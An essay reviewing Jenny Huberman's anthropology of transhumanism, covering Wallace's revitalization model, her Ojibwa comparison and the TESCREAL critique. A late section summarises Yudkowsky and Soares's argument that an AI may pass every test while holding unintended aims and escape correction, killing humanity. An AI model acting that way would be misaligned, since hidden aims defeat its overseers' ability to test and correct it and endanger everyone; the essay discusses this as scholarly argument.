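# Jenny Huberman's anthropology of transhumanism and the critique of singularitarian AI thinking

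## Who is Jenny Huberman, and how did she study transhumanists?

Jenny Huberman is a cultural anthropologist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City (UMKC). Her second book, *Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars*, is about the movement that wants to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Cambridge University Press published it in December 2020, with a 2021 copyright date. Cultural anthropologists study how groups of people live and what they believe, usually by comparing one group with others, and Huberman treated American transhumanists as one such group.

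Huberman's UMKC faculty profile, *Jennifer Huberman*, lists a 2006 doctorate from the University of Chicago and a first book, *Ambivalent Encounters* (2012), about Western tourists and the children who worked in the informal tourist economy of Banaras, India. She later began to write about how people mourn and remember the dead in the digital age. In 2018 she published an article on mind cloning (the proposed copying of a person's mind into software) as a form of immortality, and she returned to that theme in the transhumanism book. Her third book, *The Spirit of Digital Capitalism* (2022), examines how entrepreneurs and venture capitalists justify new ways of making money from digital technology. She argues that they promise to free and enrich people while also watching them and making their livelihoods less secure. Like the transhumanism book, it discusses powerful promoters of technology,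 but it is more openly critical of them.

### The vocabulary

Huberman (pp. 21–22) quotes the definition of transhumanism given by Humanity+, the movement's representative body, formerly called the World Transhumanist Association. Humanity+ defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement's members hold that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance the intellect, body and psyche. The field covers the promises and dangers of those technologies and the ethics of using them, so worry about what technology might do is part of how the movement describes itself.

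The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Huberman cites for the term, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) that far exceeds that of any present human. By this definition, a person who stayed healthy for a thousand years would be posthuman even if they were no cleverer than people are now.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, though its definition is disputed. In Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, the anthropologist Jon Bialecki explains that AGI matters so much to transhumanists because a machine smarter than its makers could design a still smarter machine, and so on, with each improvement larger than the last. This would lead to a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Singularity is the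 predicted point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. *Transhumanism* (Farman 2022), an encyclopedia entry by another anthropologist of the movement, traces the concept to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993 and credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with spreading the broader, associated idea of an intelligent universe.

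A singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity and thinks people should prepare for it or bring it about. Singularitarians and transhumanists overlap, but someone with a magnet under her skin may call herself a transhumanist and have no view about superintelligence. This distinction is important for Huberman's evidence.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Farman quotes a 2002 analysis in which Bostrom counted as an existential risk a future where human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman. Farman calls this paradoxical, since people could survive indefinitely and the outcome would still count as a disaster.

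### From hostility to comparison

Huberman's book began with her bad reaction to *Virtually Human* (2014), by the inventor and chief executive Martine Rothblatt. She read it while working on mourning. Rothblatt proposes that people store their thoughts, memories, feelings and preferences in a "mindfile", which software would run as a "mindclone", a working replica of the person's mind. When the body died, the mindclone would not feel that it had died, but would miss the body roughly as an amputee misses a limb. Huberman recalls on page 1 that she found this alien and "kind of horrifying". She pictured a great-great-grandmother's avatar at Thanksgiving dinner and digital offspring campaigning for their civil rights, and kept putting the book down to tell herself that it was crazy.

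Then she noticed that most of the scholars who wrote about transhumanism had reacted in much the same way. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had called it the most dangerous idea in the world. The philosopher Gary Elkins had faulted transhumanists for a defective understanding of human nature, because they suppose that information is the essence of a person. Huberman objects (p. 11) that anthropologists would find it strange if a colleague passed such a verdict on the Nuer of South Sudan or the Ilongot of the Philippines. Their working rule is cultural relativism, which means trying to understand a group's beliefs in their own context before judging them, but doesn't require holding that all beliefs are equally true. So instead of asking, as Elkins did, whether a person really is information, she took up the question she credits to anthropologists, which is what would lead somebody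 to think so. She set out to compare transhumanist ideas of the person, the family and the good life with those of people in other times and places.

Huberman gives a practical reason on page 8 for putting understanding before critique. Anthropologists know of too many interventions that went wrong because the people behind them were quicker to criticise than to analyse.

That argument fits transhumanists less well than it fits the Nuer. Huberman is presumably thinking of interventions by outsiders who do not understand the lives they meddle in. By her own account, though, transhumanists are among the people intervening, with money, access to politicians and plans for the whole species. She recognizes this. She suspects that their power is what makes scholars so anxious about them, and she calls understanding the first step in a debate, which leaves room for the debate itself. Her rule still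 seems sound for critics who want their criticism to be accurate, but the need to protect a vulnerable group no longer gives it much support.

The chapter on immortality illustrates this comparison. In *Ancestors and Avatars*, Huberman (2020) compares mind cloning with the many ways people have turned their dead into ancestors, and asks what makes a given kind of immortality conceivable and desirable. She adopts a definition of ancestors as people who live on in the memory of others through what they have passed on to them. Ancestors therefore need descendants who remember them, while a mindclone needs a good mindfile, which its owner can compile alone. Huberman sees in this a reluctance to depend on other people for one's survival, and suggests in a note that it may be especially strong among Americans. Russian transhumanists, by contrast, draw heavily on Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century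 thinker who hoped that technology would let the living resurrect their forebears and who considered this a duty of children to their parents. The comparison has no bearing on whether a mindclone would be conscious or would be the same person, but it draws attention to a possible motive for wanting one that a reader of Rothblatt alone could easily miss.

Elsewhere in the book, she compares transhumanist ideas of the self with those of the Ojibwa, an Indigenous people of North America, and transhumanist ideas of the body with those of the Kayapo of Brazil. She also asks whether transhumanism is a revitalization movement, the anthropologist Anthony Wallace's term for a deliberate, organised effort by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. She knows these reference points are old, and on page 5 she calls her "back to the future" approach "woefully unfashionable". The book also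 serves as an introduction to anthropology for students. According to Public Books, she is betting that concepts anthropologists made for small non-Western societies should also suit communities that so far exist only in transhumanists' imaginations.

### What she read and whom she met

Most of Huberman's evidence comes from transhumanists' public statements. She read their books, published interviews, blogs, websites and discussion forums, and listened to their talks. She gives several reasons for this in her account of her methods (pages 17–20). Transhumanists do not live together in one place where a researcher could settle among them. They meet at conferences and conventions, and much of the American movement grew up online. Some of the best-known figures were very hard to reach, though she found transhumanists in general "incredibly verbose". She also wanted an overview of everything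 transhumanists propose, which long immersion in a single group would not have given her.

Huberman and her colleague Michelle Smirnova obtained a grant to attend the BDYHAX conventions in Austin, Texas, in 2018 and 2019, and to interview over forty people from the do-it-yourself transhumanist and biohacking communities (p. xi). Huberman also held long Skype interviews with transhumanists she had met at conventions and other gatherings. James Hughes, a sociologist and former president of the World Transhumanist Association, answered her emailed questions about the American movement.

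Forty interviews is a respectable number for a movement this small, but the choice of interviewees limits what they can show about its most influential members. Huberman cites one estimate of between 10,000 and 25,000 transhumanists worldwide, and the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in 2005. Biohackers, or "grinders", put chips and magnets into their own bodies to extend their senses. They favour open-source technology, object to selling enhancement for profit and, by Huberman's description on pages 9–10, lean towards socialist politics much more than the investors do. She says the most influential American transhumanists have been highly educated and mostly white men with libertarian views and Silicon Valley fortunes. The grinders' opinions are not a guide to what those men think, especially about superintelligence, which has little to do with implants.

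Huberman's material on AI comes from published writings. This is reasonable, since the writers she discusses have published a great deal. But on page 10 she reports the argument of the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci that Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others use popular science books to win public attention and research funding. If Geraci is right, the books are good evidence of the future these writers promote, but weaker evidence of how confident they are in private or what they do differently because they expect the Singularity.

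Huberman narrows the picture further by concentrating on people who call themselves transhumanists, though she admits that the line sometimes blurs. Many scientists and engineers work towards transhumanist goals without using the label, while some of the movement's loudest advocates do no research of their own. Her choice suits a study of what the label means to the people who claim it, but it mostly leaves out someone like an AI researcher who expected superintelligence but had no interest in living forever and disliked the word "transhumanist".

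### The dispute over fieldwork

For about a century, anthropologists have treated fieldwork as what defines their profession. In the 1920s, Bronislaw Malinowski insisted that they live among the people they study for long periods and attend to the details of daily life. Abou Farman, who did this kind of fieldwork with American transhumanists, complained in 2019 that until recently few of the scholars and journalists who wrote about the movement had spent much time with its members. His complaint predates Huberman's book, but she quotes it in note 15 to her introduction and accepts that some readers will see her method as a limitation.

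She replies that anthropology is defined by a way of asking questions that draws on and adds to the comparative study of humankind (p. 20), rather than by its methods. If methods defined it, the growing number of sociologists, political scientists and journalists who do fieldwork should call themselves anthropologists too. She cheerfully places herself nearer to E. B. Tylor and James Frazer, who compared societies from their libraries in the late nineteenth century, than to Malinowski.

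This fairly answers the charge that the book is not anthropology, but Farman's complaint can also be read as one about evidence, which defining the discipline does not address. People who live alongside a group see where its members' conduct departs from their manifestos. Huberman more or less grants this when she says the fieldworkers will have insights into the movement that her book cannot offer.

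Those fieldworkers have each studied one part of it in depth. Farman studied Americans who pursue immortality, especially through cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He argues that they look to science to restore the purpose it had earlier taken from the universe. Anya Bernstein worked in Russia, where she found transhumanists more collectivist and more concerned with kinship than the American libertarians. Bialecki studied Mormon transhumanists, whose existence counts against the idea that religion and transhumanism are incompatible. David Valentine studied entrepreneurs who want to settle space. He warns against treating their talk of the species' survival as mere cover for profit, which is close to Huberman's own advice about understanding first.

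An anthropologist can take transhumanists seriously and still criticize them, however. After years of research among them, Farman concludes that they value only the kind of intelligence that computers can reproduce, and that the futures they promote endanger people already in precarious positions. This judgement is harsher than readers would expect from Huberman based on her introduction.

Journals inside and outside anthropology reviewed the book. Oliver Dürr (2022) wrote a four-page review for a journal of philosophy, theology and the sciences, and Bialecki (2024), in *Huberman, Jennifer. Transhumanism*, reviewed it for the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*. Huberman's publisher reprints a favourable passage from Bialecki's review, in which he calls the book a solid teaching text. He also calls it a corrective for readers tempted to accept transhumanists' view of transhumanism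 as an escape from humanity, when it is arguably one more example of being human. Tomasz Sieczkowski translated the book into Polish as *Transhumanizm* (2023).

Bialecki's earlier essay in Public Books gives a reason to be careful with that praise. He observes that anthropologists tend to see continuity where there may be a sharp break, and that they assume people will muddle along in their established ways as circumstances change. He does not aim the remark at Huberman, but a scholar who looks for precedents among ancestors and the Ojibwa will probably find some, and the Singularity is by definition a claim that precedent will soon stop being a guide.

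## What does Huberman say about the Singularity, superintelligence and existential risk?

Huberman discusses AI mainly in two chapters, neither devoted to it, and explains transhumanists' fear of it differently in each. In the first chapter (pp. 21–46), a history of the American movement, she describes transhumanists starting to stress extinction after their early optimism ran into trouble. In the fifth (pp. 127–154), which is about the self, they worry because they expect to depend on beings more powerful than themselves, as the Ojibwa did. She doesn't try to reconcile the two explanations, and the second is much stronger.

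### How the movement came to talk about extinction

The history follows a model from Wallace (1956), who argued in *Revitalization Movements* that very different attempts to remake a culture go through the same process. In a settled society, people share what he called a mazeway, a picture of the world that helps them cope with life. When conditions change and this picture no longer helps, some people cling to old habits while others try new ones, and the culture breaks down. A movement may then form around a new picture. Huberman describes the course of such a movement in six phases.

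| Phase | What happens in Wallace's model | What Huberman finds among transhumanists |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeway reformulation | A visionary, often after a dream or hallucination, proposes a new way of living | Several visionaries, many of them readers of science fiction |
| Communication | The prophet preaches and promises benefits to converts | A magazine, conferences, online forums and many manifestos |
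| Organisation | Disciples gather and divide up the work | The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998 |
| Adaptation | The movement meets resistance and adjusts its message | Less optimism, a more academic tone, better relations with religion, a turn towards social democracy |
| Cultural transformation | Most of the population accepts the new way | Wide influence but few members |
| Routinisation | The new way becomes normal in everyday institutions | Not yet |

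Huberman argues that transhumanism arose from the stress of the Cold War, when decades of fear of nuclear annihilation gave Americans an apocalyptic sense of the future. She admits that southern California in the late 1980s does not look like a society in distress, since its technology industry was booming (p. 26). In her account, evangelical Christians and transhumanists responded to this fear in opposite ways. Evangelicals put their hope in faith and the return of Christ, while transhumanists responded with "almost maniacal optimism" (p. 29) and expected science and free enterprise to save people from death.

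The evidence for this is thin. Huberman quotes the evangelists Hal Lindsey, Stephen Quayle and Billy Graham on the end of the world, but she quotes no early transhumanist on the bomb. Quayle's attack on transhumanists dates from 2003, so it tells us little about how the movement began. Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for about forty years when the movement took shape, so the Cold War alone does not explain its timing. The technology boom seems at least as good an explanation.

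Huberman's case is stronger for the new vision itself. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Morrow, a Silicon Valley lawyer, founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down, and their principles included "perpetual progress" and "dynamic optimism". Both men had taken new surnames to mark their commitment to a better future, and this change resembles the personal transformation that Wallace expected of prophets. Huberman presents the Singularity as one vision among several in this history, and she mentions in a note that many scholars have compared it to the Rapture, when some Christians believe Christ will take believers up to heaven.

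Huberman acknowledges that Wallace's model does not fit the pioneers of American transhumanism, who came from privileged backgrounds, while Wallace's prophets had often suffered loss or hardship (p. 31). She explains this with the anthropologist David Aberle's idea of relative deprivation, which means that people feel deprived when life falls short of what they think they can legitimately expect. Someone who expects to live for centuries may well feel deprived by a life of eighty years. Wallace favoured the same idea in an encyclopedia article, *Nativism And Revivalism*, so the pioneers' privilege does not refute the model. But relative deprivation applies to almost anybody who wants a better life and thinks it possible, including many people who never start a movement.

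Transhumanists have also failed to convert a majority. Their movement is still small, and Huberman notes that many Americans find its aims abhorrent (p. 41). In the encyclopedia article, Wallace required only that a "controlling portion" of the population accept the new code. A movement with friends among investors and government officials might come closer to that than its size suggests, though Huberman does not pursue the idea. She concludes that it may be too early to say whether transhumanism is a revitalization movement at all (p. 46). Wallace allowed for movements that stall partway, so it is hard to see what would clearly count as a failure of the model.

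### Did the need to adapt produce the fear?

Existential risk enters Huberman's account in the adaptation phase. After 2000, she writes (p. 37), the exuberance of the dot-com years gave way to a gloomier mood, which she links to the attacks of September 11, the financial crash of 2008, global warming and concern about AI. Transhumanists changed their message in response. Her first example is Bostrom's paper on extinction scenarios, which covers asteroid strikes, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. She dates it to 2001, and Farman quotes the same analysis from its 2002 publication.

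Her other example is the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's statement of principles. The 1998 version argues that people are more likely to benefit from new technology by embracing it than by banning it. It says it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" prevented the benefits, but it also warns of a war or other disaster in which advanced technology wipes out intelligent life. The 2009 version acknowledges "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies" and concedes that not all change is progress. It lists reducing existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that should receive heavy funding.

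The emphasis did change, but the worry was already there in 1998, before any of the events Huberman names. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association that year, so he had helped to organise the movement before he wrote his extinction paper in 2001. The 2008 crash came too late to explain that paper.

Huberman lists Bostrom's paper alongside a renamed journal and a friendlier attitude to religion. This invites the inference that transhumanists worry about existential risk because the worry helped their movement adapt, though she doesn't quite say so. Wallace chose his original terms more carefully. In 1956 he described adaptation and the other five phases as "functions" that occur during a period of revitalization, meaning jobs that the movement needs done. A concern can do such a job even if people hold it for other reasons. Similarly, a drug company may win public trust by publishing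 the side effects of its pills, but its chemists could still have found those side effects by looking for them.

To show that the need to adapt produced the concern, a historian would want letters or drafts in which transhumanists changed the Declaration because critics had complained. It would also help to know whether they talked about extinction more when outsiders were attacking them. Huberman offers neither, and her published sources were unlikely to include such letters. Her account of the shift does draw on a 2010 essay by an insider, James Hughes, who called the new attitude "anti-millennial realism", but his description would also fit people who had simply thought harder about the dangers.

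Extinction is also an odd subject to choose for this purpose. Wallace wrote in the encyclopedia article that a movement sometimes wins over its opponents by changing its code to "remove the fears of the reluctant". Telling people who are already nervous about AI that it might kill everyone will not obviously calm them. But it might make transhumanists look responsible, and Huberman does argue (p. 38) that they were trying to build a more academic and ethical image. That is probably the best argument for her reading, but it doesn't show whether transhumanists believed what they were saying.

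### The Ojibwa and their powerful neighbours

Huberman takes the explanation in the fifth chapter from Alfred Irving Hallowell, an American anthropologist who worked in the 1930s among the Ojibwa of the Berens River, near Lake Winnipeg. His main essay on the subject, *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), became especially influential only years later, in anthropological research on animism, according to the journal article *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism*.

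Hallowell's central observation is that the Ojibwa counted some beings other than humans as persons, among them the sun, the thunder and the characters of their myths. He called these beings "other-than-human persons". The Ojibwa called many of them "our grandfathers", the same word they used for old men. Both kinds of grandfather gave blessings that increased a person's power and could impose taboos in return. The Ojibwa did not think everything was alive. When Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were living, the man thought for a long time and said no, but some were.

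Huberman draws several consequences from this (pp. 131–133). The Ojibwa explained events by asking who had caused them. They expected the sun to rise as one expects a neighbour to keep to his habits, without assuming that it followed a natural law. They ranked persons by power, and the *pawáganak*, the beings they met in dreams, were all more powerful than any human. These beings could help or harm people, so the Ojibwa treated them with respect and tried to build good relations with them through giving and sharing. They also constantly suspected that somebody might wish them ill.

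Huberman acknowledges that transhumanists at first seem nothing like this (p. 138). They believe in impersonal natural laws, which they hope to master, and they tend towards confidence. The resemblance is in the future they describe, which they expect to share with mindclones, robots and other machines that will count as persons. Some have begun to act accordingly. In 2003, at a mock trial during a lawyers' conference, Rothblatt argued a motion to stop a company from disconnecting a conscious computer.

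### Ranking by intelligence

Huberman writes that transhumanists ask who is more intelligent, whereas the Ojibwa asked who was more powerful (p. 144). Transhumanists apply the question to both people and machines. She points to the investor Peter Thiel's fellowships, which pay young people to leave college and pursue their own ideas, and accept about one applicant in a hundred. She notes that transhumanists often call their critics sheepish or timid, and that they heavily quote Einstein, Nietzsche and other great thinkers, as if to claim a place beside them. She also observes that admirers value Kurzweil for predicting the future and for making computers behave as if they were alive, abilities very similar to those the Ojibwa took as signs of power.

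Kurzweil goes furthest, calling intelligence the most powerful force in the universe and treating it as both the product and the purpose of evolution. He finds human thinking "dramatically suboptimal" compared with that of machines, because people learn slowly and cannot copy a skill from one head to another. After the Singularity, he expects people to need artificial additions to their minds to find their way around. In the last of his six epochs of history, intelligence spreads through all matter and the universe "wakes up". Unlike many transhumanists, he would still call the resulting beings human, because he thinks going beyond one's limits is what humans do.

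Huberman's observation seems right about Kurzweil and much of the movement's behavior, but it covers two different things. One is esteem for cleverness, which a Thiel fellowship confers, and the other is a prediction about which beings will be able to control which others. How much people admire cleverness doesn't affect how likely that prediction is to come true.

Her own chapter also contains an exception. Hughes, whom she quotes on page 142, bases the rights of future beings on self-awareness and desire. Both a dim posthuman and a brilliant one would meet that standard and be citizens. So at least some transhumanists who care a great deal about intelligence do not use it to decide who has rights.

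### What will the machines want?

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* by comparing humanity's position to that of gorillas, and this comparison matters most to Huberman's argument. He writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would similarly depend on a machine that greatly surpassed human intelligence. Huberman sees a paradox in this, because transhumanists set out to master the world through science but may end up in a world where, like the Ojibwa, they depend on the wishes of powerful persons (p. 149).

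Once people see themselves as dependent in this way, she argues, they have to ask about the machines' intentions. Daryl Nazareth, another transhumanist she quotes, says the real question is how the machines will view us. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expects a benevolent "global brain", spread across people and computers, with almost divine attributes. Elon Musk, who does not call himself a transhumanist, has said that AI is highly likely to destroy humanity. Huberman counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among the hopeful because of his long 2001 report on how to design a "Friendly AI" that would be benevolent towards people.

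This explains the worry better than her first chapter does, because it starts from what transhumanists believe. Anyone who expected to live under a more powerful being would want to know what it wanted. The comparison also highlights an easily missed step from being more intelligent to being in charge. People control the fate of gorillas partly because they have tools, numbers and thousands of years of shared knowledge. One clever person alone in a forest controls very little. Bostrom argues for this step at length, but Kurzweil often writes as if intelligence and power were the same thing.

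The resemblance is closest in the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer simulation run by more intelligent beings. Bostrom has considered the risk that they might switch it off. Kurzweil suggests that we try to be interesting, since the beings would be less likely to end a simulation they enjoyed watching. As Huberman says (p. 152), this amounts to winning the favour of the powerful, although the Ojibwa did it through respect and gifts. There is little else to try, because nobody can inspect or alter the simulators.

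### Where the comparison breaks down

People would have made a superintelligent machine, whereas the grandfathers in Ojibwa myths had existed from time immemorial and human beings could only deal with them as they were. AI developers choose what a system learns from, test it in thousands of invented situations, and retrain it if they dislike the results. Huberman comes close to this point when she cites Kurzweil's remark, reported by Nazareth, that intelligent machines would not be like invading Martians because they would be our own creations, but she does not consider how this affects her comparison.

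The Ojibwa, like engineers, tested their beliefs. Hallowell writes that for them the crucial test was experience. The old man who said that some stones were alive had seen a large one roll around a ceremonial tent behind his father, and said that others had seen it too. The bigger difference is that engineers can change the thing they are worried about. How reassuring this is depends on whether their tests and corrections would still work on a machine more intelligent than they are, a question to which Yudkowsky's later writing is highly relevant.

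Yudkowsky already put much more weight on the danger in a chapter on AI in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Huberman cites a chapter by Hughes from the same book, so she could have read Yudkowsky's when she wrote. She could not have known *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that developers train modern AI systems without understanding what the training produces. A system may behave well in every test and still have aims that nobody intended, and if it is powerful enough, people will get no second chance to correct it. They conclude that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Readers who know Yudkowsky only from Huberman's account would think he was an optimist with a design plan.

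His later view also fits the Ojibwa pattern less well than his earlier, hopeful view did. The Ojibwa feared ill will, and Huberman accordingly asks whether AI will be benevolent or malevolent, but Yudkowsky and Soares mostly fear indifference. In their scenario, the machine kills people because it has other uses for the resources that keep them alive. Respect and gifts would not help, since people could offer nothing that the machine would want for long.

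## How does her account compare with the TESCREAL critique?

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres write about many of the people in Huberman's book, including Bostrom, Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky, but they think these people's ideas are dangerous and want to defeat them. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres, a philosopher, recalls in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* having been a "true believer" in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres gave talks at longtermist organisations and published dozens of articles defending the view, but decided by the end of 2019 that it was bad philosophy and could justify extreme actions. Huberman was horrified at first, but moved towards patient comparison.

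Gebru and Torres published their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Huberman's book came out more than three years earlier, before they coined the acronym, so she cannot have been answering them. The comparison here is analytical and does not trace influence in either direction.

The acronym stands for seven ideologies, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes roughly as follows.

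| Ideology | Central idea | Prominent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, Max More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality can grow without limit, with help from free markets | Max More, Tom Morrow |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will bring about the Singularity | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
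| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and sentient machines should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
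| Longtermism | Improving the far future matters more than almost anything else | Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Nick Bostrom |

Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating these ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies have a common ancestry and many of the same members. They all promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse. Their leading figures share discriminatory attitudes, especially about intelligence, and rich supporters have given them great influence over the technology industry. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres also gives a practical reason for wanting a single word, pointing out how many of these movements Bostrom alone has belonged to.

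### Eugenics and designer babies

The paper's most serious charge is that the pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenics. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people he considered gifted to have more children. Later eugenicists also prevented people they considered unfit from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model.

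Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. They regard the TESCREAL ideologies as its clearest example. The main link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, a biologist who named transhumanism in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

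Gebru and Torres also offer evidence about the attitudes of a founder's successors, since his other commitments do not show what they believe. Globaia's guide mentions messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement neo-eugenic. It also quotes Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that would have deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

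This is damning evidence against the people who wrote those messages and designed that system. But Gebru and Torres say such attitudes are pervasive, and quotations alone cannot show how common an attitude is. A survey of members or a count of how often others on the mailing list objected would help.

Huberman's Cold War explanation is compatible with the eugenics genealogy because she asks why the movement formed at a particular time and place, while Gebru and Torres ask where its ideas came from. Each account also fills a gap in the other. Tracing the ideas back to Galton helps explain why transhumanists care so much about intelligence in particular, which fear of the bomb does not. But it doesn't explain why they organised in the late 1980s, which Huberman's account addresses.

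The two accounts come closest on selective reproduction. A clinic can already create several embryos, test their genes and implant the one the parents prefer. Bostrom has written about using such selection to raise intelligence, and the biophysicist Gregory Stock expects many parents to want control over their children's genes. Huberman reports both men's views neutrally (pp. 167–173) in a chapter on kinship, where she considers what would happen to the family if people designed their children, or raised digital and robotic ones. Gebru and Torres see the wish to breed cleverer people as a continuation of the old eugenic project with better technology.

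Defenders of embryo selection usually reply that parents would choose it freely, whereas the state forced eugenics on people. If eugenics was wrong only because it was coercive, this is a good reply, since a couple choosing between embryos has little in common with a Californian official ordering a sterilisation. But if it was also wrong to rank people's worth by their supposed intelligence, private choices could repeat that wrong.

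Huberman's concept of technonormativity would help Gebru and Torres. She discusses it at the end of her chapter on the body (pp. 123–126), using the term for social standards that make technological enhancement the measure of an adequate person. Transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body as one wishes. But if most applicants for a job had enhanced memories, the others might not find work without the procedure, even though nobody forced them to have it. Parents choosing embryos could come under the same pressure. This objection to designer babies doesn't depend on tracing transhumanism back to Galton, and it would hold even if no transhumanist were prejudiced.

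### One bundle or several movements?

Most replies to Gebru and Torres concern the bundling. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (*Asterisk*, 2024), the writer Ozy Brennan concedes that the concept has a use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths. But they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would make no sense to a medieval peasant who had not been told about liberal democracy.

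Brennan complains that Torres treats these background assumptions as a creed, as if anyone who accepted one of the seven ideologies accepted them all. Effective altruists can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres denies having claimed otherwise, and says that some effective altruists care about neither AGI nor longtermism and are not TESCREALists. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, but they claim that the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

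That answer makes the thesis more plausible but harder to test. If a person can belong to one of the movements without being a TESCREAList, someone has to specify how many of the beliefs a TESCREAList must hold. A survey could show whether people who hold one of the seven views are much more likely than other people to hold the rest. If so, the bundle would be a real pattern of belief, but if only a few dozen famous people held most of the views, it would be a social circle, possibly a very powerful one.

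James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the TESCREAL concept from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They were responding to the idea as Gebru and Torres had presented it before the *First Monday* paper. They argue that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets and overlooks a tradition of socialists and social democrats who also hoped that technology would transform human life. They made the case again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they discussed what was wrong with the acronym and what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

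The comparison with conspiracy theories seems unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely largely on published manifestos and reported investments, and their argument doesn't require a secret plot. The point about left-wing futurists is better, and Huberman's book supports it. She distinguishes libertarian transhumanists from "democratic" ones (pp. 9–10, 39–40 and 225–226), who want governments to make sure that everyone benefits from new technology. Her chapter on economics compares the libertarian plan for abundance, which relies on inventors, entrepreneurs and "technophilanthropists", with the democratic plan, which relies on democratic government and a guaranteed means of subsistence. Transhumanists who want to tax billionaires have no obvious place in the TESCREAL bundle, which is defined partly by the billionaires in it.

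Hughes, however, is the best-known democratic transhumanist, and he also advised Huberman. She thanks him in her acknowledgements (p. xii), while warning that he may disagree with some of what she wrote. He has a stake in how prominent his wing of the movement appears. But he was not her only source of evidence that the movement is divided. She met the left-leaning grinders herself, and in note 8 to her introduction she cites Anya Bernstein's warning against generalising from California to transhumanists everywhere.

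Huberman gives good reason to doubt that transhumanists all share the same politics. But the grinders and the Russians were not funding AGI, so she gives much less reason to doubt what Gebru and Torres say about the people who fund AI companies.

### Safety, money and power

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their history being right. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do. The builders of AGI want a system that can do almost any job, and they do not agree on how to define AGI, so nobody can write an adequate set of tests. One of their examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise research and solve mathematical problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Gebru and Torres prefer "well-scoped" systems with a defined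 purpose, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language.

General-purpose AI has become far more capable since 2022, so Galactica's mistakes are a poor guide to what such systems can do now. They are still hard to test, because a system that can do more has more uses to check. An ordinary laptop has no defined purpose either, and regulators deal with this by testing the particular medical device or flight-control system that contains the computer. This works less well for a chatbot that people consult directly about taxes or chest pain. Its developers can test for dangers they have thought of, but they will miss others. The argument gives good reason to distrust any company that calls a general system safe without qualification. It doesn't show that every such system is too dangerous to use, because that depends on how often the system fails, how badly, and what people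 would use instead.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page introducing the paper, summarises its most political claim, that AGI builders harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of safety "to evade accountability". The harms include the treatment of Kenyan workers who earned as little as US$1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Gebru and Torres argue that warnings of a future apocalypse draw attention away from people like these and let the companies present themselves as humanity's guardians. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies their argument to anti-Black racism and adds that fear of an AI apocalypse has spurred AGI builders to try to be first, despite some temporary calls to stop.

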